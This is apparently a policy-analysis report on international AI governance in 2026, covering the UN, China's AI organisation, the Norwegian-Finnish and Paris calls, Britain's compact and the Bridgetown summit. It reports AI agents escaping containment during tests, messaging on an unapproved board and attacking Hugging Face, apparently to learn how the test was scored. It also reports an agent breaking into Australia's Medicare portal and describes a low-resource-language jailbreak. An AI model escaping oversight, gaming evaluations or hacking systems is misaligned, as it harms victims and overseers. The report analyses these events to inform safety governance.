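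Even a smaller number would mean that the Dialogue reached further than any of the summits. The Assembly's annual debate also showed wide interest, with speakers raising AI in 128 of 194 statements in September 2026, up from five four years earlier. But attendance is a weaker measure of inclusion than drafting or signing. In Geneva there was no text to draft or sign, so the newcomers could speak but not yet change anything.

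### What developing countries asked for

Most requests from developing countries are for the means to use AI. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the Dialogue, said that some countries have strong infrastructure and research while others still struggle with internet connections. Her Estonian colleague Rein Tammsaar added that many developing countries fear they will never catch up. Guterres has asked for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. That is less than three per cent of the investment that Reliance Industries alone pledged at the New Delhi summit. The 2024 resolutions did not set up such a fund, and the summit charters included no funding pledges.

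Civil society groups from the South wanted more than access. In July the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of campaigners, made five demands in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They asked governments to end "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South to build AI for others. Their other demands included rules against corporate impunity, fairer governance of data, and public investment in computing power for the whole world.

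The campaigners' remaining demand borrows a principle from the climate convention, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a duty but rich ones must do more. The principle is hard to apply to China, because climate negotiators count it as a developing country with lighter duties, yet it is one of the two leaders in AI. China can claim lighter duties if they depend on a country's income, but its duties would be almost as great as those of the United States if they depend on who builds the most capable models. The campaigners did not exempt China, since they accuse both American and Chinese corporations of running a system that "lacks legitimacy".

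The campaigners and some Southern governments want different things from the same companies. India courted foreign investors in data centres at New Delhi, although Indian researchers expect the centres to strain cities that already lack water. Finance ministers see new data centres as a source of jobs and tax revenue, but the campaigners may see them as another case of extraction. Public computing power would suit both groups, but it would need funding.

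Developing countries also disagree with one another. Liberia wants the Security Council involved, whereas Brazil preferred the General Assembly. Pakistan and Indonesia signed up to China's new organisation in Shanghai five months after India joined an American-led coalition for chips and minerals. The Russian draft split the Group of 77. When diplomats speak of what "the Global South" wants from AI, they usually mean more help with access, the one request on which almost all these countries agree.

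### China's offer, from an initiative to an organisation

In October 2023, two weeks before the first AI summit at Bletchley, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a meeting on China's Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure projects. He called for equal rights to develop AI and a larger voice for developing countries. After the Assembly adopted China's resolution in 2024, China and Zambia founded a Group of Friends at the UN to promote capacity-building, and the group includes diplomats from dozens of countries.

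The most complete version is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points cover digital infrastructure, open-source cooperation, data, energy use, common standards and help for developing countries. Under the point on safety, governments would assess risks, build testing systems and share information about threats. The plan has no deadlines, budget or penalties. By the measures used for the summit texts, it is therefore no stronger than the New Delhi declaration, although it does include safety, which the governments at New Delhi avoided.

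Li also proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes it as an intergovernmental body. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

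Unlike the summit declarations, the treaty is legally binding, but it creates an organisation whose aims impose no duty on developers. A member could meet those aims without changing how any model is built or tested. The organisation's practical value will depend on the training, computing power and models it offers. China can contribute useful models, since Chinese companies publish many of the best ones that anyone can download and adapt. A university in Laos can run one on its own machines without asking permission or sending data abroad. American companies keep their strongest models behind paid services and can withdraw access.

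### Wider participation or a following

The case that China is widening participation rests mainly on its work at the UN. Its resolution addressed capacity-building, which rich countries' summits had neglected and to which no other large power gave as much attention at the time. Diplomats from any country could propose changes, and the Americans did before the General Assembly adopted the resolution with their support. China has also backed the Panel and the Dialogue, where it has one seat or vote like every other country.

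The Shanghai organisation looks more like an attempt to build a following. China proposed it, hosts it and will probably be its largest source of money and technology. Only 29 countries founded it, against more than 140 that co-sponsored the resolution. The comparison is slightly unfair, because joining an organisation, unlike co-sponsoring a resolution, requires a decision at home and perhaps a fee. Still, roughly four in five of the co-sponsors did not become founders, either because they were waiting to see what membership would bring or because they did not want to be seen taking sides.

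The language China uses also serves both developing countries' interests and China's own. At the Council in September 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned others not to make countries choose between technological camps. Zeng and colleagues criticise American export controls in similar terms in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum based in China. They argue that such controls have not stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation. Many developing countries share the complaint. But when China puts "non-discriminatory" into a text on capacity-building, a delegate who supports the text to get training for nurses also endorses China's side in the dispute over chips.

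A country can join and still make its own decisions. Indonesia, for example, signed both the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Shanghai agreement in 2026. A government may reasonably take help from China, tests from Britain and investment from the United States, and use each offer to bargain with the others. Bargaining becomes harder if the help ties the government to one supplier's chips, cloud services and standards, which are expensive to replace.

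The new organisation would be more like the UN if its members had equal votes, its budget did not come mostly from one country, it had staff from outside China and its secretariat could publish criticism of a Chinese model. If Beijing picks the leadership and the projects, the organisation is better understood as a tool of Chinese foreign policy, though it could still bring useful technology to its members. Washington's alternative has the same problem. Kratsios told the Council that the United States wants its "allies and partners" to share in the benefits of AI, which suggests that a country must be an ally or partner to benefit.

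### How Beijing talks about risk at home

At home, Chinese officials talk more about AI's dangers than their offer to developing countries would suggest. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. That year's national emergency plan had already listed AI among the things for officials to monitor. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 by a standards committee and revised in 2025, describes systems that might one day acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people, a scenario that few Western governments have put in an official document.

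In the terms used by Morsut and Rhinard, this is mostly risk-based framing. The danger is grave, but the remedies are standards, monitoring and technical assessment, and there is no named enemy. The thing to be protected is often the stability of the state and society, and Chinese speakers add humanity when they address foreigners. Zeng and colleagues, writing for an international audience, include a chapter on preventing major global risks and another on the needs of developing countries. So Chinese experts discuss the danger abroad, and China's diplomats spoke of a runaway horse at the Council in 2023. But the danger has a much smaller place in what China offers to developing countries than in what it tells its own officials.

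One explanation is that the audiences need different things. A ministry in Zambia that needs computing power has little use for warnings about self-replicating software, while provincial officials and companies in China must carry out whatever safety rules Beijing makes. China also discusses risk with the government that matters most on that subject, and in September the two countries reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. On this reading, Beijing is choosing the subject that suits each partner, not hiding anything. China also has a commercial reason to say less about risk to developing countries, because a supplier of models gains little from warning its customers about them.

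The difference also exists in law. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow interim rules from 2023, which require security assessments for some services, and must label synthetic content under rules from 2025. These binding rules concern the content of answers, including its political acceptability, more than loss of control. They apply to services inside China, so a Chinese model that a clinic in Vientiane downloads comes with no such assessment for users in Laos, and nobody can recall it if a fault turns up later. The Laotian government could write its own rules, but it would need people who can test the model, which is the kind of capacity China has promised to help build.

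## The Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call, September to November 2026

When governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023, loss of control over AI was still hypothetical. By September 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers at least twice. In the following weeks, leaders issued two international texts on the safety of frontier AI, one initiated by Norway and Finland and the other issued at a meeting in Paris.

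### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents. It had meant to isolate them, but METR found in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unapproved board. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought their main motive was to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

The other break-in happened earlier, in June, but became public later. An OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to the Australian technology publication Information Age. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

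The break-ins made it easier to present AI as a security threat, because people can picture an event with a victim and a date more easily than a hidden capability. But nobody died, and an official who wanted to play the break-ins down could fairly describe them as one company's failure to secure its own tests.

Two other developments pushed governments in the same direction. In early August, leading AI companies signed an appeal for state regulation (Knudsen 2026, *KI-gigantene vil trekke i bremsene*). The Norwegian headline compared the situation to an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. The Trump administration had also cut off access to Fable, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. *Andy Burnham's AI Question* (Manthorpe) described a "major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI and who were urging their governments to act. They feared losing access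 to AI, which is a development concern, and this may have engaged some governments that the fear of losing control of AI would not have moved on its own.

The Norwegian-Finnish text covers the break-ins in one sentence, which names no company, victim or date. Its signatories say that AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", which fits the attack on Hugging Face closely. Albanese signed it two days before he disclosed the Medicare break-in. The Paris text mentions no past incident. President Macron came a little closer to mentioning one in a post that day, writing that AI's rapid progress brought real risks to collective security and that people had already seen this. Leaving out names probably made the Paris text easier to agree on, since OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed it.

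### What Norway and Finland asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They wanted to keep the most advanced models under humanity's control, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report on the launch for Norway's public broadcaster, similarly quoted Støre as wanting "better control".

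The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders first praise AI's potential and then warn of "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". They make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
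- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

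The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing, but a company can drop its own rule whenever it likes, as several did with their pledges to pause. Testing becomes mandatory when a government requires it by law. Most of the signatories lead governments and could propose such a law, but they do not promise to.

Testing before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either, because the agents broke out during a test. Its purpose is to prevent the release of a model that no outsider has examined. Shared incident reporting would better address the events of 2026. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia about the June break-in as soon as it knew, the Australian government might have heard months earlier, and other governments could have checked their own systems. But the leaders set no deadline for reports and did not define a serious incident.

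The development framing appears in only one clause, where leaders call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised developing countries help with nuclear technology. The leaders promise no comparable help with AI and only ask those who write safety rules not to make the gap worse. The only capability they want to spread is model evaluation. A Kenyan regulator could use that, for example to check whether a model's safeguards hold in Swahili, but the text doesn't mention funding for it.

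The two aims can also conflict. If states met because a model had become dangerous, they would probably restrict it, and the countries that did not yet have it would wait longest for access. The leaders do not say which aim should take priority.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The launch list has 22 signatures from 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and presidents or heads of government signed for the other states. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's list had 21 states a day later. Thirty-two states had joined by 20 November.

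| Region | New Delhi declaration | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 37 | 11 | 5 |
| North America (US and Canada) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Rest of Asia | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Oceania | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 20 | 9 |

More than half of the first signatories were European, but the others were not the usual participants in safety summits. South Africa is on neither the Bletchley nor the New Delhi list. Kazakhstan had helped found China's AI organisation in Shanghai two months earlier. Kenya had belonged to the network of testing institutes since 2024, Singapore had signed at Bletchley, and the United Arab Emirates will host the AI summit of 2028. A security text can therefore attract governments outside Europe. But Singapore and the Gulf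 states are rich, so Kenya and South Africa were almost the only signatories representing poorer countries, and no government from Latin America or South Asia signed at the launch.

None of the 20 states is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the three strongest developers, so it was easy for them to ask for duties that would fall mostly on other countries' companies. That doesn't make the request wrong. States without nuclear weapons have asked the nuclear powers for similar restraint since the 1960s, and they too stood to gain from it.

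According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the appeal by 22 September. The United States made its reason public the next day, when Michael Kratsios rejected any new global structure at the Security Council. The appeal asks governments to explore such a structure.

For the others, the best evidence is what they did next. Britain was already preparing its own agreement, and France held its own meeting seven weeks later. France, Britain and Japan all signed the Paris text, which credits the Norwegian-Finnish appeal with laying groundwork for cooperation, so they presumably accepted the appeal's account of the danger. They may have disliked the proposed institution, or preferred leading an initiative to joining one. China had just founded its own organisation and publishes many models that nobody could withdraw after a failed inspection. India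 had built its summit around access and had avoided asking developers to accept binding duties. These are inferences, and for China and India they rest only on earlier policy.

### An institution to verify and convene

Proposals for an international AI body are older than the appeal. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) described four kinds: a commission of experts to establish the facts, an organisation to set standards and monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced systems, and a joint project for safety research. The UN's scientific panel now does part of the commission's job. The institution Støre and Stubb have in mind is closest to the standard-setting organisation, and it would have no duty to spread access.

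The UN's advisory body considered a new agency in 2024 and did not recommend one at that stage, but it thought member states might need one with powers to monitor and verify if the risks became more serious. The governments that signed in September evidently think the risks have reached that point, or are close enough to it to start discussing an agency.

"Enable verification" could mean that inspectors visit data centres and examine test records, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear plants, or only that the institution publishes methods for national regulators to use themselves. This ambiguity probably helped to collect signatures.

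The power to convene states is the most original part of the proposal. It works only if somebody defines a threshold, such as the point at which a model can break into well-defended networks without help, somebody tests each model against it, and whoever finds that a model has crossed it tells the institution. Today companies do all of this, under frameworks they write and revise themselves. Until governments have their own thresholds and evaluators with guaranteed access, companies would in effect decide when states meet. The appeal also does not say what states could do once they had met.

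A body of this kind could exist without American consent. The General Assembly appointed its scientific panel over American opposition. But the body could not inspect a laboratory in California without that consent, and any appeal to the Security Council would be subject to American and Chinese vetoes.

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, another proposal from 2023 by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, offers a partial way round this. It calls for an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to export chips and other inputs to them, which would give countries a commercial reason to accept the rules. The scheme works only if the members' markets are large or they control something that others need. The European Union could make it costly to stay out, and the Netherlands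 is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. It is unclear whether these governments would risk a trade dispute with Washington over the scheme.

### What states and companies signed in Paris

Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. France had left the companies' Seoul commitments out of the programme of its 2025 summit, but it now published a *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* that cites them as groundwork.

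States and companies signed a single text, which was new, as they had signed separate ones at Seoul. The two published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as of 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies and four civil society bodies, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, and lists no civil society bodies. The declaration remains open to new signatures.

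The Canadian version calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list "verification", which may have been added late.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. The international network of testing institutes, which had dropped "safety" from its name a year earlier, is to help make the methods accessible in different regions.

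The promises on responsibility fall mainly on developers:

- They will disclose what their models can do, the models' limits and the known risks.
- They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices".
- They will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use".
- They acknowledge the risk that users will strip the safeguards out of a model they have downloaded, and want to address it without losing the benefits of open models.

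On early warning, governments and companies will work towards alert systems and a common way to classify incidents, and will share information about serious incidents. They will also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments will offer employees confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without retaliation.

The shutdown promise is the part most relevant to the July attack, because it covers models that a company is still testing. But a developer cannot shut down a model that others run on their own machines. At Seoul, companies had promised to give up a model in extreme cases, but in Paris they promised only to build a way to shut models down, without saying when they would use it.

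| | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with enough access for evaluators | Common framework; outside evaluation where appropriate |
| Shutdown | Not covered | Mechanisms for models within the developer's control |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Governments and companies share alerts and a classification |
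| International body | Explore an institution for standards, verification and convening | Explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Poorer countries | No wider gap in access; expertise and evaluation for all regions | Evaluation methods more accessible across regions |
| Who signed | Governments and the European Commission | Governments and companies; civil society on one list |

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, as did Mistral AI, although as of June Mistral still owed the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Macron nevertheless wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone.

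### Threat or risk

By Morsut and Rhinard's three signs, both texts are risk-based. The leaders describe dangers that people can manage, turn to evaluators and regulators, and ask for standards, tests and reports. They name no enemy and do not mention extinction. The Norwegian-Finnish appeal is more urgent, with its demand that governments and industry "must act now". Its proposal to convene states at a threshold somewhat resembles an emergency procedure. The Paris signatories present safety as the foundation for "safe adoption", so even this text about risk supports the spread of AI.

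Some of the same governments treated AI as a national security matter at home. On 14 October Macron devoted a whole defence council to it, placing it alongside nuclear weapons and space (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*). Meanwhile, nearly two years after the EU's deadline, the National Assembly had not yet debated in full session the law that would impose cybersecurity obligations on French companies. Bigo's advice to watch routines gives mixed evidence here, because the president had moved AI into the most secret part of the state while the ordinary rules that would protect a hospital from an AI agent were not yet in force.

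Norway and Britain signed a statement of intent three days after the Paris meeting. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers cooperation between their testing institutes as well as joint work on military AI and computing power. The ministers state that it creates no legal obligations. Norway will also make frontier safety its main theme when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The region's ministers also adopted a statement about relying too much on a few providers. In small, rich countries, the fear of losing control of AI seems to go together with the fear of depending on foreign companies for it.

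### Who gains authority, and how binding it is

States would gain most from the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, because they would share incident reports and perhaps run an institution. Evaluators would gain "sufficient access", a much stronger phrase than any the companies accepted in Paris. Under the Paris Call, developers keep control over access because they help judge what access is appropriate, and they still decide when a risk is too high.

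Neither text creates legal obligations or penalties, or appoints anyone to check compliance. The Norwegian-Finnish appeal is further from a binding rule in form, because its signatories mostly ask others to act, but closer in content, because mandatory testing and an institution with power to verify could go into a treaty almost unchanged. The Paris signatories say "we commit", but they heavily qualify their promises.

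Signatories of the Paris Call commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This could matter more than it appears to, because a company that signed would find it awkward to fight such standards where they exist. The commitment has no effect in countries without them, and an authority may also satisfy it by recognising standards that the industry wrote. Governments also recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They cite companies' need for legal certainty, but victims would benefit too, and Australia might have wanted a clear answer in September.

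A narrower subject, protecting children, attracted the most governments that week. On 10 November dozens of states signed a separate French declaration on it, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The signatories included the United Arab Emirates, which is on neither early list for the Paris Call. Speakers told the forum that children must never be exposed to untested models. A threat to children has an obvious victim and makes an obvious case for testing, and ministers can respond to it without taking a position on whether AI could escape human control. The focus on children may not be the only reason for the declaration's larger following, since it may also place fewer demands on companies.

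### The complaint about teeth and the demand for a halt

CeSIA, a French research and advocacy group for AI safety, thought the Paris Call was too weak, Stanciuc reported. The companies had promised shutdown switches and outside testing, but nobody had set shared limits on risk. In September 2025 CeSIA had helped to organise an appeal for governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The Paris Call came seven weeks before that deadline and contained no red lines.

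The criticism is right about the text. A developer could build a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, disclose this as a known risk, install a shutdown mechanism, and have kept most of its promises. The signatories can answer that fewer companies would have signed a declaration with common limits, since Google and Meta stayed away even from this one. They can also say that limits need shared measurements first, because a threshold means little while each company measures differently. The second reply is stronger, but governments at Seoul had already promised in May 2024 to develop shared thresholds, and companies still set their own two and a half years later. Safety advocates were divided. SaferAI, another French group, signed, as did LawZero.

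More than 60 civil society organisations and experts wanted governments to go much further and called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium would stop a whole industry across borders, which makes it an exceptional measure in the full sense of securitization theory. It fits the warnings Bengio and Amodei gave the Security Council better than their own proposals did.

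A moratorium without the United States, which has rejected any pause, would bind only countries that have little to stop. It would also be hard to verify, because although inspectors can find the large data centres that large training runs need, a developer can also improve a model with methods that use less computing power.

A government in the Global South might worry that a halt would preserve the lead of those who already have the best models. Supporters can reply that a halt at the frontier leaves existing models available and gives everyone else time to catch up. This would benefit a poor country more than it first appears, provided that it can afford those models. A halt would do nothing about criminals who use the models already in circulation. If only some countries stopped, the others would take the lead, which is the argument about a race that Vance made in Paris in 2025. The moratorium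 has the clearest remedy of any proposal that autumn but is the least likely to win the great powers' consent, as Sears would have predicted.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain signed the Paris Call but has been working on a larger agreement of its own. Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe reported that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By 22 September Burnham was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The next day he said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

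The plan was named the Manchester Compact on 30 November. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The prime minister's office added beneficial use to the list. Burnham warned that self-improving AI, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, "has come a lot closer in recent months", as CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) also covered the warning. Burnham's warning frames AI as a security threat, but the proposed remedies are again those of risk management.

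G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), five months after the AI summit in Geneva. The G20 has a major advantage over the two texts of autumn 2026 because its members include the United States, China and India. Only five of the 20 states that launched the Norwegian-Finnish appeal are members: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The African Union is also a member, but most developing countries have no seat of their own.

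The G20's disadvantage is that it normally decides by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Britain will need wording that Washington can accept, and the text the Americans accepted in New Delhi did not contain the words "risk" or "safety". But G20 members did agree on broad AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term. Human control may be easier for Washington and Beijing to endorse than a new institution, because each can say it already insists on human control. Incident reporting and independent checks will be harder to endorse, because they would show rivals and the public what goes wrong inside a country's leading companies.

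Burnham has put this agreement ahead of a British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This order is defensible because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British statute would reach them only through the British market. But Britain is home to Google DeepMind, and Google has not signed the Paris Call. A law requiring incident reports and independent checks from that one company would not need the other leaders' consent, and it would give Burnham something to show them in Manchester.

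## Bridgetown, November 2026: a small state hosts a safety summit

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no seat in the G20, and it had endorsed none of the declarations from the earlier AI summits. On 23 November 2026, its government and the United Nations hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The summit took its title from the security framing and much of its agenda from the development framing, so it is a good test of whether a government has to choose between them. Prime Minister Mia Mottley thinks it doesn't, and according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, she called safety and inclusion inseparable because a state that cannot understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people.

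Mottley had made a similar case about the climate. In the Bridgetown Initiative of 2022, she asked development banks to lend more, on easier terms, to countries exposed to disasters, treating finance as a form of protection.

### Who came, and what they could agree

The UN expected about 150 participants, some online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The most senior foreign officials the UN announced were ministers from Norway and Finland. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the UN also expected Chinese experts, heads of safety institutes, company leaders and members of its Scientific Panel. More than 250 delegates took part, by Xinhua's count. President Macron and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, sent video messages.

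These ranks are modest. Presidents and prime ministers had signed the Norwegian-Finnish appeal themselves in September. A diplomat can only repeat Washington's position, and an expert cannot commit Beijing to anything. But the hosts had not planned a negotiated outcome, so nobody needed the authority to sign one. They also kept military uses off the agenda, as the General Assembly had done in its work on AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, raised them anyway, saying that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lay with two countries and a few companies. He also repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

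Governments did not negotiate a text, so none could block or weaken one, but none had to endorse one either. Participants issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The call's title makes humanity the referent object, as a macrosecuritization would, and its request for investment is the kind a development minister could make.

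The hosts' descriptions of the danger were stronger than the request, and neither host asked for emergency powers. Mottley told reporters that AI left to act on its own would threaten national security. Guterres wanted to protect states from the firms that own AI systems. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he spoke of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and said that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people.

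### Why capacity might count as safety

The argument for treating capacity as a safety measure has three steps. First, the danger reaches countries that build no AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that models may come from a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere". Second, a government that wants to protect people from a foreign model must be able to find out whether it is safe, notice when it does harm, and stop using it. Third, these tasks require trained staff, computers, laws and contacts abroad, which many governments lack. If the steps hold, spending money on these things makes people safer.

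The Non-Proliferation Treaty also linked security to development, but through a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for peaceful nuclear technology. The hosts at Bridgetown claimed that one investment could serve both purposes, which would remove the need for such a bargain.

Testing in local languages fits the claim best. In a brief published the day before the summit, the Scientific Panel wrote that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer in California is unlikely to find out what its model tells a patient in Haitian Creole about a dose of medicine, but a small team of native speakers could do so in a few weeks without a laboratory like Britain's.

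Such tests can also protect rich countries. In 2023 researchers at Brown University took harmful requests that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, almost always refused in English and translated them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several languages, they got usable answers to 79 per cent of the requests. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but anyone with a translation program can exploit a gap in one language.

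The second kind of capacity is responding to attacks. Gill cited figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. These teams take reports of break-ins, trace how the attacker got in, warn others who run the same software and help restore systems. The Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no team.

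The contrast is real but needs qualifying. Five hundred teams is roughly six per rich country, which suggests that the count includes teams inside companies and agencies. The comparison leaves out middle-income countries, where most people in the Global South live, and it counts Barbados as rich because the World Bank classes it as high-income. Having a team also does not guarantee protection, since Costa Rica had one when ransomware hit its government in 2022.

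Computing power is the least certain of the three. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of it through shared regional GPU pools. Sharing makes sense for small islands that could not each keep a data centre busy. A regional pool would let a university run and test a downloaded model as much as it likes. But the strongest American models run only on machines that their owners control, so testing those depends more on the developer's permission than on chips. Countries could also use the pool entirely for farming apps and tourism chatbots. These may be worth having, but they would not make anyone safer, so the argument holds only for money that goes to testing, response and regulation.

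It has another weakness, which matters more for international rules. Australia has a testing institute and plenty of response teams, yet its government heard about the Medicare break-in months late because it had no report from OpenAI. No amount of capacity in Bridgetown would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, either. Investment in the countries at risk can reduce the damage, but if it replaces duties on developers, the potential victims end up doing the work. According to The Next Web (2026), the Scientific Panel's first report warned that poorer nations may be unable to inspect the systems they depend on and that developers still run many of the safety assessments themselves. Capacity addresses only the first problem.

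### The kill switch and the hacked bank

Mottley's own proposals did put duties on developers. In a public conversation with Guterres, she agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said "it has to be a condition of the sale" that the buyer can end the service.

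A ministry can easily turn off a model it has contracted for itself by cancelling its account. It is harder when a bank or telephone company has built a foreign model into its services, because turning off the model may also stop payments or calls. A useful condition of sale would therefore have to require the seller to act on a shutdown order within a fixed time and keep records of what the system did. The buyer would also need a way to work without the model, since a hospital that has dismissed the people who used to do the job cannot really turn it off.

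The switch would also need limits at home. Governments have often shut down the internet during protests and elections, and a power to cut off AI models could be used the same way. A law could name who may use it and on what grounds, and require a court to review any order to use it within days.

Even a well-designed switch works only on systems a country has bought. It would do nothing against a criminal abroad who uses a model to attack a Barbadian bank, or against an agent that escapes from a test in California. It also lets a country stop using a seller's system but doesn't protect the country if the seller withdraws, and a small state needs that protection just as much. The Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable that year.

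Liability covers the case that the switch misses, and a harmed country can benefit from it without having a laboratory. If a company expects to pay for what its agents do in Bridgetown, it has a reason to contain them in California. Collecting the money would be difficult, because Barbados would have to prove whose agent broke in, win in court, and enforce the judgment against a company that may own nothing on the island. The first step takes the forensic skill of a good response team, so the proposal still depends on capacity.

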